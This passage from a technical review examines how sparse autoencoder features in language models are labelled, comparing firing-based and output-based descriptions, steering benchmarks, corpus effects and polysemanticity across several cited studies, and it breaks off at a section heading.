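The team compared three ways of writing a description. In each case, GPT-4o mini writes the text, but from different evidence:

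- **MaxAct** uses the passages that activate the feature most, as most public labels do.
- **VocabProj** uses the 50 tokens at the top and the 50 at the bottom of the feature's logit-lens list.
- **TokenChange** uses the 20 tokens whose logits rise most and the 20 whose logits fall most when the feature is turned up on 32 random snippets of text.

VocabProj and TokenChange are output-based, meaning the model that writes the description gets no information about where the feature fires. The team estimates that, for Gemma 2, they also need roughly 100 to 1,000 times less computation.

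The sample included 40 random features per layer from each of several SAEs. The steering test gave these pass rates, in percent:

| SAE features | MaxAct | VocabProj | TokenChange |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, residual stream | 49.2 | 56.5 | 54.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MLP layers | 49.6 | 48.2 | 53.1 |
| GPT-2 small, residual stream | 44.1 | 42.8 | 43.4 |

MLP layers are the parts of the model that process each token separately. The 95% confidence intervals extend 2 to 3 points on either side.

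For Gemma 2, the usual kind of label had a pass rate of 49.2%. If the judge either recognises the match or guesses blindly, it recognised the match for about 24% of features, compared with about 35% for VocabProj. Both figures are low, but weak steering, the negative values and mistakes by the judge also lower the score, so the result doesn't show that three-quarters of the labels misdescribe the effect of steering.

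The advantage of output-based descriptions also depends on the model. Gur-Arieh and colleagues report it for every set of features in their main results. But it disappears for GPT-2 small, whose results they call noisier, and VocabProj has no advantage on the Llama MLP features. On the firing test, MaxAct passed for 56.4% of these Llama features and 44.4% of the GPT-2 features, compared with 20% to 26% for the output-based descriptions.

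Descriptions that drew on both input and output evidence did best overall. On the Gemma residual-stream features, adding either kind of output evidence to the activating passages raised the firing pass rate to about 67%, roughly 10 points above MaxAct alone. It is a little surprising that output evidence helps to predict *firing*. This suggests that five top passages are often too few to show what a feature responds to, and that the tokens it promotes narrow the possibilities. In some cases the output-based description was a broader version of the label.

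Gur-Arieh and colleagues also used output-based descriptions to look for inputs that activate "dead" features, which had not fired on any text in Neuronpedia's data. They activated 62% of the dead residual-stream features they tried, but only 9% of those in MLP layers. Most of the successes came from a prompt with only a beginning-of-text marker and one ordinary token. Full sentences written from the descriptions worked in only 12% of the successful cases. So the tokens a feature promotes can help find an input that activates it, but this is weak evidence that the descriptions capture what the feature represents.

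### Better labels for firing

If labels fail the steering test because they describe the firing context badly, better labels should fix much of the problem. In *SAEExplainer*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran both tests on labels of different quality for the same features, which provides a useful check on this explanation.

For their own method, He and colleagues train a language model to write labels directly from a feature's decoder direction. The model first learns to imitate Neuronpedia's labels. It then proposes six labels for each feature, and another model writes four texts to fit each label. He and colleagues train the first model further, using labels whose texts activate the feature strongly as good examples and those whose texts activate it less as bad ones. They do this twice.

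They compared the results with Neuronpedia's default labels, written by GPT-4o mini, and with labels GPT-5 wrote for the same website. Each cell below shows the pass rate on the firing test, then the steering test, for 300 features the trained model had not seen.

| Model and layer | Default label | GPT-5 label | SAEExplainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 | 62.7 / 62.7 | 77.0 / 63.3 | 77.3 / 71.0 |
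| Gemma-2-9B, layer 31 | 70.3 / 57.3 | 86.3 / 64.0 | 84.3 / 72.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 15 | 49.0 / 69.3 | 63.3 / 70.0 | 68.0 / 76.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 25 | 56.0 / 69.0 | 77.3 / 75.7 | 77.7 / 77.0 |
| Gemma-2-27B, layer 10 | 67.3 / 64.0 | 72.7 / 62.0 | 82.7 / 67.7 |
| Gemma-2-27B, layer 22 | 38.3 / 33.0 | 46.7 / 40.0 | 51.0 / 38.3 |

These numbers aren't directly comparable with those of Gur-Arieh and colleagues, who used a different judge and mostly different models. Comparing the columns is more informative. Replacing the default labels with GPT-5's raised the firing pass rate by about 13 points on average, but the steering pass rate by only about 3. In the shallower layer of each model, the steering rate either barely changed or fell. Bad descriptions of when a feature fires therefore seem to explain only a small part of the steering failures. Paulo and colleagues (2024), cited by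 Arad and colleagues, had similarly found that labels that scored better on firing were, if anything, slightly worse at describing a feature's effect.

SAEExplainer's labels did better than the default labels on the steering test in all six layers, and better than GPT-5's labels in five. Its training rewards only firing, so the improvement in steering may come from reading the decoder direction, which determines what steering adds. GPT-5 sees only text. But reading the direction isn't enough by itself. Activation Oracles, an earlier method that also reads it, scored only about 1 point higher than the default labels on average, compared with about 8 points for SAEExplainer. The gain over GPT-5 is uncertain. In layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B, where He and colleagues tested the difference, it was 6 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0 to 12.

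The two goals also seemed to conflict. When He and colleagues increased the number of candidate labels per feature from 2 to 10, the final labels got better at producing texts that activate the feature but did worse on the steering test. Their explanation is that selecting for the highest activation favours narrow labels and loses some of the broader meaning.

In Gemma-2-9B, SAEExplainer's steering pass rate was lowest at 90% of the model's depth, although its firing pass rate there was above 80%. Arad and colleagues found the strongest effects on output in late layers. Both results can be true because a feature can have a strong effect that its label doesn't describe. If late features often fire on one word and promote the next, as the "hair" feature may do, a label trained to describe firing would describe the first word rather than the one the feature promotes.

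### Choosing features by their effect

The output score needs only one run of the model per feature, so a researcher can calculate it before steering and discard features with low scores. Arad and colleagues tested this by generating 50 short texts per feature and counting how many tokens from the feature's list L appeared in each. The average count was about 0.5 to 0.6 without filtering, and between 1.1 and 1.4 among features with an output score of at least 0.9. Discarding the same number of features at random made no real difference.

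This test is somewhat circular, since the output score and the count use the same 20 tokens. A feature that makes one of these tokens likely after "In my experience," tends to make it likely elsewhere too. AxBench, a steering benchmark that Wu and colleagues introduced in 2025, is a more independent test because it scores the output against a written concept. A language model rates each steered response 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, for fluency and for following the instruction. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings. Ratings of 1, 2 and 2 give 1.5, but any 0 makes the overall score 0, so a fluent response that lacks the concept gets no credit.

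Wu and colleagues found that SAEs steered worse than several simple alternatives. Arad and colleagues reran the benchmark on the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B, with and without the filter. The table compares their scores with some that AxBench reported.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoRA (small trained changes to the model's weights) | 0.602 | 0.580 |
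| ReFT-r1 (a direction trained on examples of the concept) | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| SAE, as AxBench reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, rerun without a filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

Arad and colleagues report that filtering improves scores two- to threefold, but they compare their filtered scores with AxBench's original ones. Their own unfiltered scores were already higher than AxBench's, perhaps because they drew different instructions or because the judge is unstable. Filtering raised their own scores by 86% at layer 20 and 21% at layer 31. They also say that filtered SAEs reach 90.7% of the best comparable method's score at layer 20. That percentage is consistent with using LoRA's score of 0.602 as the baseline. It would be about 87% of ReFT-r1's score of 0.630.

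A bigger concern is that the filter removes concepts along with features, because AxBench pairs each concept with one feature. The filtered average covers only the concepts that remain, while the scores for LoRA and ReFT-r1 come from the full benchmark. Those methods might also do better on the remaining concepts, which could be easier to express in single words. The result is good evidence that the output score identifies features that steer well, but weaker evidence that SAEs can match trained methods on a concept chosen in advance.

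Jørgensen and Hansen got further gains from a mostly different approach. They took posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their own questions, and looked for features that fire on a large share of the tokens in posts with a given tag. A feature that does this for posts tagged "baseball" gets the label "baseball". They kept only tags with at least 50 posts and features with an output score of at least 0.001, then took the 50 best matches.

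On AxBench, with tags from several of the forums, these features scored about as well as LoRA but below prompting. The baselines were AxBench's reported scores and a new run with 100 random features under their Neuronpedia labels. Simpler labels explain some of the improvement, because prompting also did better with them. They can't explain all of it, because the selected features steered better than random ones even when both kept their original Neuronpedia labels.

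Jørgensen and Hansen were surprised that removing the output-score filter made only a modest difference. This seems to conflict with Arad and colleagues' conclusion that activations do little to predict which features steer well, but the two studies use activations differently. A feature can reach its highest value on one word without responding to the rest of the passage, as the "primary" feature probably does. A feature that fires throughout a post about baseball is more likely to represent the topic. Jørgensen and Hansen also kept only 50 matches from SAEs with about 131,000 features, so their result shows only that some features steer toward the same thing they fire on.

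In *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, Liu, Wang and Zou (2026) steer with many features at once. Existing methods rank features by how differently they behave on examples of wanted and unwanted output, then use the top k. To test whether this ranking finds the best set, Liu and colleagues kept the top 50 features and drew another 50 at random from the next 100. Some of these mixed sets steered better than the top 100. With 32 random draws, a few would probably beat the top 100 by luck, so this result alone is weak evidence about the ranking.

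The proposed fix uses the features' decoder directions, which determine what they add to the model's activations. SAEs often split one concept into several features with similar decoder directions, and some of these may rank low because they fire less. The method therefore takes high-ranking features and adds others with similar decoder directions, giving less weight to the less similar ones. It doesn't measure any feature's effect before selecting it.

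Liu and colleagues added this step to four existing selection methods and tested them on two models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-2-7B, with three tasks: making text more positive or negative, making it less toxic, and resolving conflicts between the prompt and what the model had learned. The success rate rose in all 24 comparisons, but by less than 2 percentage points in 19 of them. The largest gain was in reducing toxicity in Llama-2-7B, from 80.8% to 85.3%. The baselines all select SAE features, so these gains don't show how the method would compare with LoRA or prompting on AxBench. They also tested a method without an SAE, which adds the average difference in activity between wanted and unwanted examples. It did worse on most tasks, but on knowledge conflicts in Gemma-2-2B it reached 60.3%, about the same as the best SAE result of 60.1%.

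## When the label is wrong

When steering a feature produces output that doesn't match its label, the simplest explanation is that the label doesn't describe the feature accurately. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) describes a feature labeled "references to coffee" in one of the last layers of Llama-3.1-8B. The feature fires on both "coffee" and "coffin", apparently because it responds to the letters "coff" rather than to the drink. Ronge and colleagues had the model continue a sentence about five people lowering something at a funeral. Without steering, the model wrote about a coffin. When they turned the feature down strongly, it used words like "casket" instead.

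This side effect is what one would expect from a feature that fires on "coff", though it would baffle someone who trusts the label. Firing and steering agree here, and only the label is wrong. Similarly, a feature labeled as exposure to hazards or influential experiences also fires on "exposure" in photography, and turning it down removed the word from a passage about camera settings. Ronge and colleagues picked such examples as warnings and don't estimate how common they are.

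Each step of making a label can introduce errors: choosing the corpus, setting the cut-off for top passages, having a language model (the explainer) write the description, and scoring that description.

### The corpus

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* that the label a neuron seems to deserve can depend heavily on the choice of corpus. They ran sentences from four corpora through BERT, an early language model from Google, and read the ten sentences from each corpus that most activated a given neuron. For neuron 221 in the final layer, the top sentences from Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. Those from Wikipedia passages began with a date and described an event, such as a British pilot ramming a German bomber in 1940. In those from novels, somebody pulled an object out of a briefcase, a pocket or a coat. Each list would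 support a confident label, but the three labels would have nothing in common.

Neuron 221 was not unusual. Two annotators read lists of ten sentences without knowing whether the sentences were a neuron's top-activating ones or random. Both found a pattern in 80% of the lists for neurons, compared with 14% of the random lists. Across the four corpora, a neuron had 2.5 different patterns on average.

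The annotators also found patterns in 82% of the lists for random directions. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this to BERT placing similar sentences close together and each corpus in its own region. Within one corpus, the sentences furthest along any direction are therefore often close to each other, and so similar. A coherent list of top examples is thus weak evidence that the model uses a direction for anything.

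Pooling the corpora might not help. When Bolukbasi and colleagues compared each neuron's top ten activations from two corpora, the ranges overlapped only 38% of the time. In the other cases, all ten sentences from one corpus activated the neuron more strongly than any of the ten from the other, so a pooled top ten would contain only one of the two patterns.

These were neurons and random directions in an older model, and SAE training at least selects directions that help rebuild the model's activity. But SAE labels also come from ranked passages. The feature imagined earlier, which responds to any abbreviated record from the end of a shift, would be labeled "clinical notes" if the passages came from a hospital's archive and "stock records" if they came from a warehouse's.

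### Whether weak activations count

The explainer usually receives at most a few dozen passages, though the feature may be active on many thousands of tokens. Researchers disagree about how much weight to give the remaining activations.

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) examined the full range of activations for a feature that responds to Arabic script in a small one-layer model. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active. That share is 98% where the activation is above 5 and 25% where the feature is barely active.

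The argument for ignoring weak activations is that they have little effect, because a feature's output shrinks with its activation. In a one-layer model, the effect on the logits is proportional to the activation, apart from a normalisation step. Bricken and colleagues acknowledge that for larger models the argument rests on conjecture and heuristics. Templeton and colleagues add that rounding weak activations to zero can make features more specific without making the reconstruction much worse. *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* reports a similar benefit from SAEs that keep only a fixed number of the largest activations on each token.

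*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a 2024 LessWrong post, uses Anthropic's own graph to dispute the label of the Golden Gate Bridge feature. Anthropic's automated ratings mark the median text that activates the feature as irrelevant to the bridge, and by the author's rough reading of the graph, the label fits less than 10% of the activations. The author compares the name to calling water "the drowning liquid". If a code-error feature had the same problem, a system that shut the model down whenever the feature fired would raise many false alarms, and one with a higher threshold would miss real errors.

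A reader replied in a comment under the post that each activation should count in proportion to its size, but agreed that weak ones can't be dismissed. For example, a model might represent deception through weak activations of several features at once, even if none of their labels mention deception.

How well a label fits therefore depends a lot on whether tokens are counted equally or weighted by activation. Suppose a feature fires at strength 8 on 100 tokens about the bridge and at strength 0.5 on 900 unrelated tokens. The label "the bridge" fits only 10% of the tokens on which the feature fires, but those tokens account for 800 of the 1,250 units of total activation, or 64%.

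Weak activations probably matter even less for predicting steering. The earlier formula for the best decoder direction weights each token's leftover by the token's activation. If the leftover also grows in proportion to the activation, each token's weight is proportional to the square of its activation. The bridge tokens then contribute 100 × 64 = 6,400 and the others 900 × 0.25 = 225, so the bridge tokens account for about 97% of the weight. A feature like this would be unreliable for detecting mentions of the bridge, but its weak activations would do little to explain a surprising steering result.

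### The wording and the score

The explainer's labels are often vague. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) examined labels that GPT-4 had written for about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL as part of a project by Bills and colleagues. More than 30% of the labels contain the phrase "related to". One is "mentions of pizza and related food items", which might cover all Italian food or only the ingredients of a pizza. A label this vague can hide a mismatch between what a feature fires on and what it steers toward, because almost any steered output about food would seem to fit.

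Explainers can also give features different labels when the features don't differ in the way the labels suggest. Ronge and colleagues found five features in one layer of Llama-3.1-8B with different labels about coffee, such as "references to cafés and coffee culture". They wrote ten phrases to suit each label and measured how strongly all five features responded. The feature with the matching label responded most strongly for only two of the five sets of phrases. Conversely, three features in different layers, including the coffin feature, share the label "references to coffee" but fire on different words and have different effects when steered.

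A score is supposed to catch bad labels. Bills and colleagues have GPT-4 use the label to predict the neuron's activations on ten passages, five with top activations and five random, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and actual values. Only about 0.6% of the neurons scored at least 0.8. Huang and colleagues took 300 of these and tested their labels on new sentences. The neurons fired on 64% of the cases that matched their labels, and the labels covered only 50% of the cases where the neurons fired. For example, a neuron labeled "days of the week" fired on a sentence with "Wednesday" but not on one with "Thursday".

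Huang and colleagues use a simple example to show how a poor label can get a perfect score. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000" and its label says "years 2000 and 2001". The five top passages all contain "2000", so only a random passage that contains "2001" could reveal the mistake. If one passage in 1,000 contains it, the chance that at least one of five does is

1 − 0.999⁵ ≈ 0.005

or about half a percent. The label is wrong about half of what it covers, but the scoring would almost never detect this.

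Huang and colleagues counted any activation above zero, so someone who discounts weak activations could object to the 50% figure. The same rule makes the 64% figure generous, since even the weakest activation on "Thursday" would have counted as a success.

Huang and colleagues then tested whether the labels identify the neurons that the model uses for a task. In one task, the model completes "The year after 2023 is". The researchers replace the values of selected neurons with their values from the same prompt with 2000 in place of 2023. If these neurons carry the year, the model should now answer 2001.

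On most tasks, neurons selected by their labels and scores did no better than neurons selected at random. Neurons selected because their activity closely tracked the relevant words did much better. In the first layer, the 20% that tracked those words best accounted for 80% of the effect. The neurons' firing therefore contained information about their effects that the labels left out. But replacing the value of a single neuron never changed the answer, so the labels were not the only problem.

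SAE features tend to be easier to label than neurons. Using a similar automated test, Templeton and colleagues found the activations of 100 random features significantly more interpretable than those of 100 random neurons. The GPT-2 XL figures are therefore probably too pessimistic for SAEs, but any test that relies on top passages and a few random ones has the same scoring flaw.

### Feature sensitivity

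A label may fit every passage the explainer was given and also fit texts on which the feature does not fire. A feature's sensitivity is how reliably it fires on texts that resemble its activating examples. Sensitivity is hard to test with a label, because when the feature does not fire on a new text that fits the label, the cause could be either an inaccurate label or an insensitive feature.

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, avoid the problem by not using labels. For each feature, they collect 15 short passages that activate it: the ten that activate it most strongly and five drawn at random, with stronger activations more likely to be picked. From these, GPT-4.1-mini writes ten similar texts. The feature's sensitivity is the share of these new texts on which it fires, at any strength. In early trials, they also gave the model an automated label,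 but the new texts then activated the feature less often. They think this is because such labels are sometimes too general.

In Gemma Scope's SAE with about a million features at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, most features did well. But of the 1,347 features that scored at least 0.9 on a standard test of interpretability, 82 fired on five or fewer of their ten new texts, and 23 fired on two or fewer. Ten texts are a small sample. A feature that fires on 80% of such texts has about a 3% chance of firing on five or fewer out of ten, so chance may explain some of the 82, though it can't plausibly explain the 23 that fired on two or fewer.

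To test whether the new texts were just bad imitations, people rated texts without knowing where they came from. They judged 79% of the 62 generated texts that had failed to activate a feature "indistinguishable" from its real examples, compared with 83% of 24 passages that did activate the feature. The failures therefore seem to come mostly from the features.

Average sensitivity was lower in larger SAEs, at between 0.92 and 0.94 for those with about 65,000 features and between 0.85 and 0.87 for those with a million. These averages cover only features that fire fairly often and still fire when the surrounding text is cut short. In the million-feature SAEs, these requirements excluded 79% of the features Tian and colleagues sampled.

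Suppose a feature is labeled "medical text" and its top examples are all ward notes. If it fires on only half of new ward notes, anyone using it to find medical text will miss half of even the most typical cases. If it fires on nearly all of them, its sensitivity is high, which supports the label "ward notes", but "medical text" may still be wrong. That label also covers drug leaflets, journal abstracts and patients' blogs, which this test leaves out because they don't resemble the top examples.

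When a feature doesn't fire on some of the text its label describes, another feature may fire there instead. The Arabic-script feature doesn't fire on the prefix "al-", the Arabic equivalent of "the", and Bricken and colleagues found that another Arabic feature fires in exactly those places. This resembles feature absorption, where a more specific feature fires in place of a general one in some of the general feature's cases.

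Low sensitivity doesn't by itself make steering produce the wrong effect, but it can make ablation misleading. If the "medical text" feature is inactive on a ward note, ablating it changes nothing, even if the model is relying heavily on the note being medical.

### Topic and direction

A label can name a feature's topic correctly and still leave out which way the feature pushes the model, as the gender-bias feature in Claude 3 Sonnet showed. An activation is a single number that rises with whatever the feature detects. A court ruling against discrimination in hiring, a company policy that forbids it and a forum post that defends it could all activate the same feature equally. "Discrimination in hiring" would be a fair label whether steering made the model more prejudiced or less. A list of the tokens that the feature promotes may not show the direction either, since words like "women" and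 "gender" can appear both in a stereotype and in a warning against it.

Templeton and colleagues give a similar warning about features related to deception, pointing out that knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying are different things. A feature that fires on passages about liars could be involved in any of them.

Their code-error feature shows how steering can reveal a feature's effect on the output when its label leaves that unclear. When they turned the feature up on correct code, the model invented an error message. When they turned it down on code with a bug, the model predicted the output the code would have produced without the bug. With a small change to the prompt, the model also rewrote the code correctly, although this result was sensitive to the prompt's details. Later layers seem to treat the feature as a sign that the code contains an error. From the label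 "code error" alone, one might equally have expected steering to make the model write more bugs or get better at finding them.

### Accurate labels that don't predict steering

An ordinary label is based only on what makes a feature fire, so even a correct label predicts the effect of steering only to the extent that this effect matches what the feature fires on.

A feature often steers toward the same thing it fires on. Templeton and colleagues found that turning their transit-infrastructure feature up to five times its maximum made the model mention a bridge when it otherwise wouldn't have. They had interpreted the feature only from texts where it fires, and they steered on a text where it was off. They count this as compelling evidence for their interpretations, but they had chosen features like this one for their straightforward meanings.

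The radiology feature for scoliosis is a counterexample, and the small gain in steering from GPT-5's better labels suggests that there are others.

If a wrong label is the whole explanation, correcting the label using a broader sample of texts should make the steering result unsurprising. It does for the coffin feature but not for the clinical-notes feature, whose label already correctly describes what the feature fires on.

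## When one feature carries several meanings

A label can describe a feature's top examples correctly and still miss a second, unrelated meaning. Researchers developed SAEs partly to avoid mixing unrelated meanings in one feature. An SAE has many more features than the model has dimensions, so each concept could in principle have its own feature. The limit on feature activity also favours explaining each token with only a few features. In practice, some features still mix concepts.

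### A mixed feature in numbers

Suppose a feature combines medical content with a group of people, such as prisoners. Unlike the clinical-notes feature, it has the same encoder and decoder direction, (0.8, 0.6), where the first dimension represents medical content and the second represents the group. Its bias is zero.

A medical text of strength 10 is at (10, 0), so its activation is 8. An equally strong text about prisoners is at (0, 10), so its activation is 6. If no text is stronger than 10 and at least 20 medical texts are stronger than 7.5, the 20 top-activating examples are all medical, and the feature gets the label "medical text".

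Steering at strength 5 adds 5 × (0.8, 0.6) = (4, 3). The medical part is still larger, but later layers may respond more strongly to the group part. Suppose each unit of the medical part adds 0.5 logits to medical words, and each unit of the group part adds 2 logits to words about prisoners. Then medical words gain 2 logits and prisoner words gain 6, so the odds of a prisoner word relative to a medical one rise about 55-fold.

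The hidden meaning doesn't always have the larger effect. If later layers responded equally to both parts, medical words would gain more than prisoner words, by a ratio of 4 to 3. Prisoner words gain more only if later layers respond over a third more strongly, per unit, to the group part than to the medical part. A mixed feature therefore explains why an unlabeled meaning appears under steering, but not why it dominates.

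The example also leaves out texts about both subjects. A prison doctor's notes at (10, 10) would have an activation of 14 and top the list, where a careful labeller might notice both meanings. The second meaning stays hidden only if such texts are rare in the labelling corpus or contain less of each concept, as at (5, 5), where the activation is 7. The omission matters because the main theories of why features mix concepts depend on the concepts appearing together.

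### Too few features, or too few active at once

One cause is a dictionary that is too small. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) demonstrates this with an SAE that has a single feature and data that contains two concepts. When the concepts appeared independently, the feature learned only the more common one. When the second concept appeared only alongside the first, in 20% of the first concept's cases, both the encoder and the decoder of the feature contained about a quarter as much of the second concept as of the first.

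Mixing the concepts lowers the reconstruction error. In another of their examples, the first concept appears alone 30% of the time and together with the second 10% of the time. Suppose the feature's encoder and decoder share the direction (cos θ, sin θ), so that θ = 0 is a pure feature for the first concept. The average squared error is then

0.3 sin²θ + 0.1 (1 − sin 2θ)

For the pure feature this comes to 0.1. The minimum is about 0.07, at an angle of roughly 17 degrees, in the direction (0.96, 0.29). This mixed feature is slightly wrong whenever the first concept appears alone, but it reduces the error by more when both appear. A stronger sparsity penalty doesn't help here, because the second concept never appears without the first, so including it doesn't make the feature fire more often.

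Chanin and colleagues looked for the same effect in real SAEs. They added 64 new features to trained SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, then continued training both the extended SAEs and copies without the new features. If the old features had contained parts of the concepts that the new ones took over, their decoder directions should have shifted along the new features' directions. They shifted more along those directions than along random ones in SAEs of every size from 128 to 65,536 features, though the shift was much smaller in the larger SAEs.

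In a separate case, a single added feature came to respond to stylesheet links in web pages. The old feature that changed most along the new feature's direction responded to "rel", the HTML attribute that such links use, so the two concepts are closely related. The measurement is good evidence that features contain parts of other concepts, but polysemanticity also requires those concepts to be unrelated, which the measurement doesn't show.

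The limit on how many features can be active at once also affects whether a feature mixes concepts. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) created data with 50 known concepts, of which 11 were active on average, and trained an SAE that could use only 5 features per input on average. Its error was 2.73, compared with 4.88 for an SAE with the correct directions and the same limit, so training favors the wrong directions. In a smaller version of the experiment, they started an SAE at the correct solution with a limit just below the true number of active concepts, and training moved it away from that solution.

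The resulting features had positive components of concepts that tend to appear together and negative components of concepts that tend not to. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the example of a French poetry feature with a negative Harry Potter component. Turning this feature down would push the model slightly towards Harry Potter, which you couldn't tell from the feature's top-activating examples.

Setting the limit on active features too high also made some features mix concepts, though many stayed correct. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso believe that most commonly used SAEs set the limit too low. Nobody knows the right limit for a real model, so they estimate it from how much the decoder directions overlap. In Gemma-2-2B, their estimate matched the limit at which SAE features best detected known concepts, which is encouraging but indirect evidence that the estimate is right.

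### The cost of single meanings

If mixing lowers the error, preventing it should raise the error. In *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026) describe a tradeoff between the number of active features, the reconstruction error and polysemanticity. They measure a feature's polysemanticity as 1 minus the squared cosine between its direction and that of the nearest true concept. A pure feature scores 0, and the medical-and-prisoner feature scores 1 − 0.8² = 0.36.

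In their simplified model, the concepts are at right angles, each is either fully present or absent, and a feature writes either all of a concept or none of it. A pure feature, which writes only one concept, removes one unit of squared error when active. A feature that writes two concepts removes two units when both are present, but counts as only one active feature. So whenever the best SAE mixes concepts, an SAE restricted to pure features needs more active features to match its error. In their experiments with 20 synthetic concepts in 6 dimensions, SAEs with purer features also had larger errors or more active features.

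They use three concepts and a dictionary with room for two features to work out when a mixed feature is worthwhile. Say the concepts are medicine, prisoners and cooking. The dictionary could have pure features for medicine and cooking and ignore prisoners, or it could replace the medicine feature with one that writes medicine and prisoners together. If both features can be active at once, the mixed feature gives lower error when more than half of medical texts concern prisoners. Suppose 20 of 30 medical texts do. The pure feature omits prisoners from those 20, while the mixed one wrongly adds prisoners to the other 10.

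Mencattini and colleagues conclude that mixing depends on how often concepts occur together, not on whether they are correlated, and construct a case where uncorrelated concepts mix. But under the rule above, uncorrelated concepts would mix only if prisoners appeared in over half of all texts. Few concepts are that common, so correlation should still matter in practice. The rule is also too strict for real SAEs, because it doesn't allow partial mixing. The single feature that Chanin and colleagues trained took on part of a second concept that accompanied the first only 20% of the time.

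Some of the tradeoff follows from the definitions, since adding a requirement can never improve the best possible result. No one knows how much requiring each feature to have a single meaning would worsen the result in a real language model.

In *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ask when an SAE can recover the true concepts. They assume that the concepts are independent and equally rare, and that the model represents them in fewer dimensions than there are concepts. They prove that an SAE with enough features exactly recovers the concepts in the limit of extreme rarity, where almost no input contains more than one. Otherwise, it may give some concepts too low a value or miss them entirely.

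In one example, two concepts with strengths 1.0 and 0.8 point in opposite directions and mostly cancel out. The SAE gives the first a value of 0.2 and the second a value of zero. A third concept, with a strength of 0.5 and its own dimension, keeps its value, so it looks like the strongest of the three. It's debatable whether the SAE is at fault, because the vector contains only the difference of 0.2, and later layers of the model couldn't recover the original strengths from it either.

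Cui and colleagues also tested SAEs on 200 synthetic concepts in 20 dimensions, and each feature responded to fewer concepts as the concepts became rarer in the data. This need not conflict with *Sparse but Wrong*, where more sparsity gave worse results, because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied how many features the SAE could use, not how rare the concepts were.

Cui and colleagues partly address this problem by giving more weight to reconstructing the parts of the model's activity that seem less mixed. On Pythia-160M, this raised an automated interpretability score in all 12 layers, by 3.8 percentage points on average. The score relies on a summary of the top examples, so it may not reflect a second meaning that appears only among weaker activations.

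Mencattini and colleagues are more generally sceptical of such scores. Under their theory, if one SAE has fewer active features and lower error than another, it should also be more polysemantic. In one set of SAEs for Gemma, an automated interpretability score ranked 89% of such pairs in the opposite order. However, their theorem concerns the best possible SAEs of a given kind, and trained SAEs may fall well short of that. A larger dictionary might also be sparser, more accurate and less polysemantic all at once. We therefore can't conclude much from the 89% about whether the score or the comparison is at fault.

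### Words with several senses

We have no list of the true concepts in a real model, but ordinary dictionaries list the senses of words. Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words*, used 1,112 pairs of sentences that share a word. The word has the same sense in both sentences in half of the pairs and different senses in the other half, such as the "space" where astronauts walk and the "space" between someone's teeth. For each sentence, they found the SAE feature that was most active on the word. Ideally, this feature would be the same for both sentences if and only if the senses match.

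The table gives the share of pairs with the same top feature, for publicly available SAEs.

| Model | Same sense | Different senses | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 94% | 62% | 66% |
| Pythia-70M | 72% | 68% | 51% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 74% | 70% | 52% |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy, so for Pythia and Gemma the top feature barely helps identify the sense. When Minegishi and colleagues trained their own SAEs on layer 4 of GPT-2 small, accuracy rose from 60% with 8 times as many features as dimensions to 67% with 64 times as many, but 128 times as many gave no further gain (66%).

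These results are weaker evidence of polysemanticity than they look. The most active feature may represent the word "space" in any sense, while less active features represent which sense is meant. The most active feature would then have only one meaning, the word itself. Minegishi and colleagues acknowledge that this feature may reflect something other than the word's meaning.

In their own example, the top features for the two senses of "space" differed. Under the logit lens, the feature for the astronaut sentence promoted "flight" and "gravity", while the one for the teeth sentence promoted "Layout" and "vacated". But both features promoted "shuttle", so the separation may have been incomplete.

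*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) compared 83 hand-written concepts with the decoder directions of an SAE for GPT-2 small. A few directions were the nearest match for dozens of unrelated concepts. This is only weak evidence that those features mix many meanings, because just 7 of the concepts had a match close enough to pass Bal's test. For the other 76, even the nearest direction wasn't very close.

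### One concept to the model, two to a person

In the synthetic experiments, the researchers know the true concepts because they put them there. For a real model, they have to judge from examples whether two uses of a feature belong together, and the model may group those uses differently.

Suppose the model treats the direction (0.8, 0.6) as a single concept and has no separate concepts for medicine and prisoners. By Mencattini and colleagues' measure, the medical-and-prisoner feature would have a polysemanticity of zero, and a "pure" medical feature would score 0.36. The scores would change only because the list of true concepts has changed, since the features are the same.

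A mixed list of examples may also share a function. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) mentions a feature in Gemma-2-9B that fires on every token after a punctuation mark. Its examples could come from recipes, court rulings and football reports. Someone who sorted them by topic would call the feature polysemantic, although one simple rule describes when it fires. The race feature in Gemma 2 may not be polysemantic either, since its varied examples may reflect a single learned association. Varied steering effects don't show whether a feature is polysemantic, because Hoang and colleagues find that a feature's effects can point in several directions depending on the context.

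People can also mistake two concepts for one. Training tends to merge concepts that occur together, and people often see a connection between them, so a list of examples may look coherent even if the model uses the two concepts separately elsewhere. Medicine and prisoners would count as separate if the model could represent either one without the other and responded differently to each. How varied or coherent the examples look isn't enough to establish whether they are separate.

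### What weaker activations should contain

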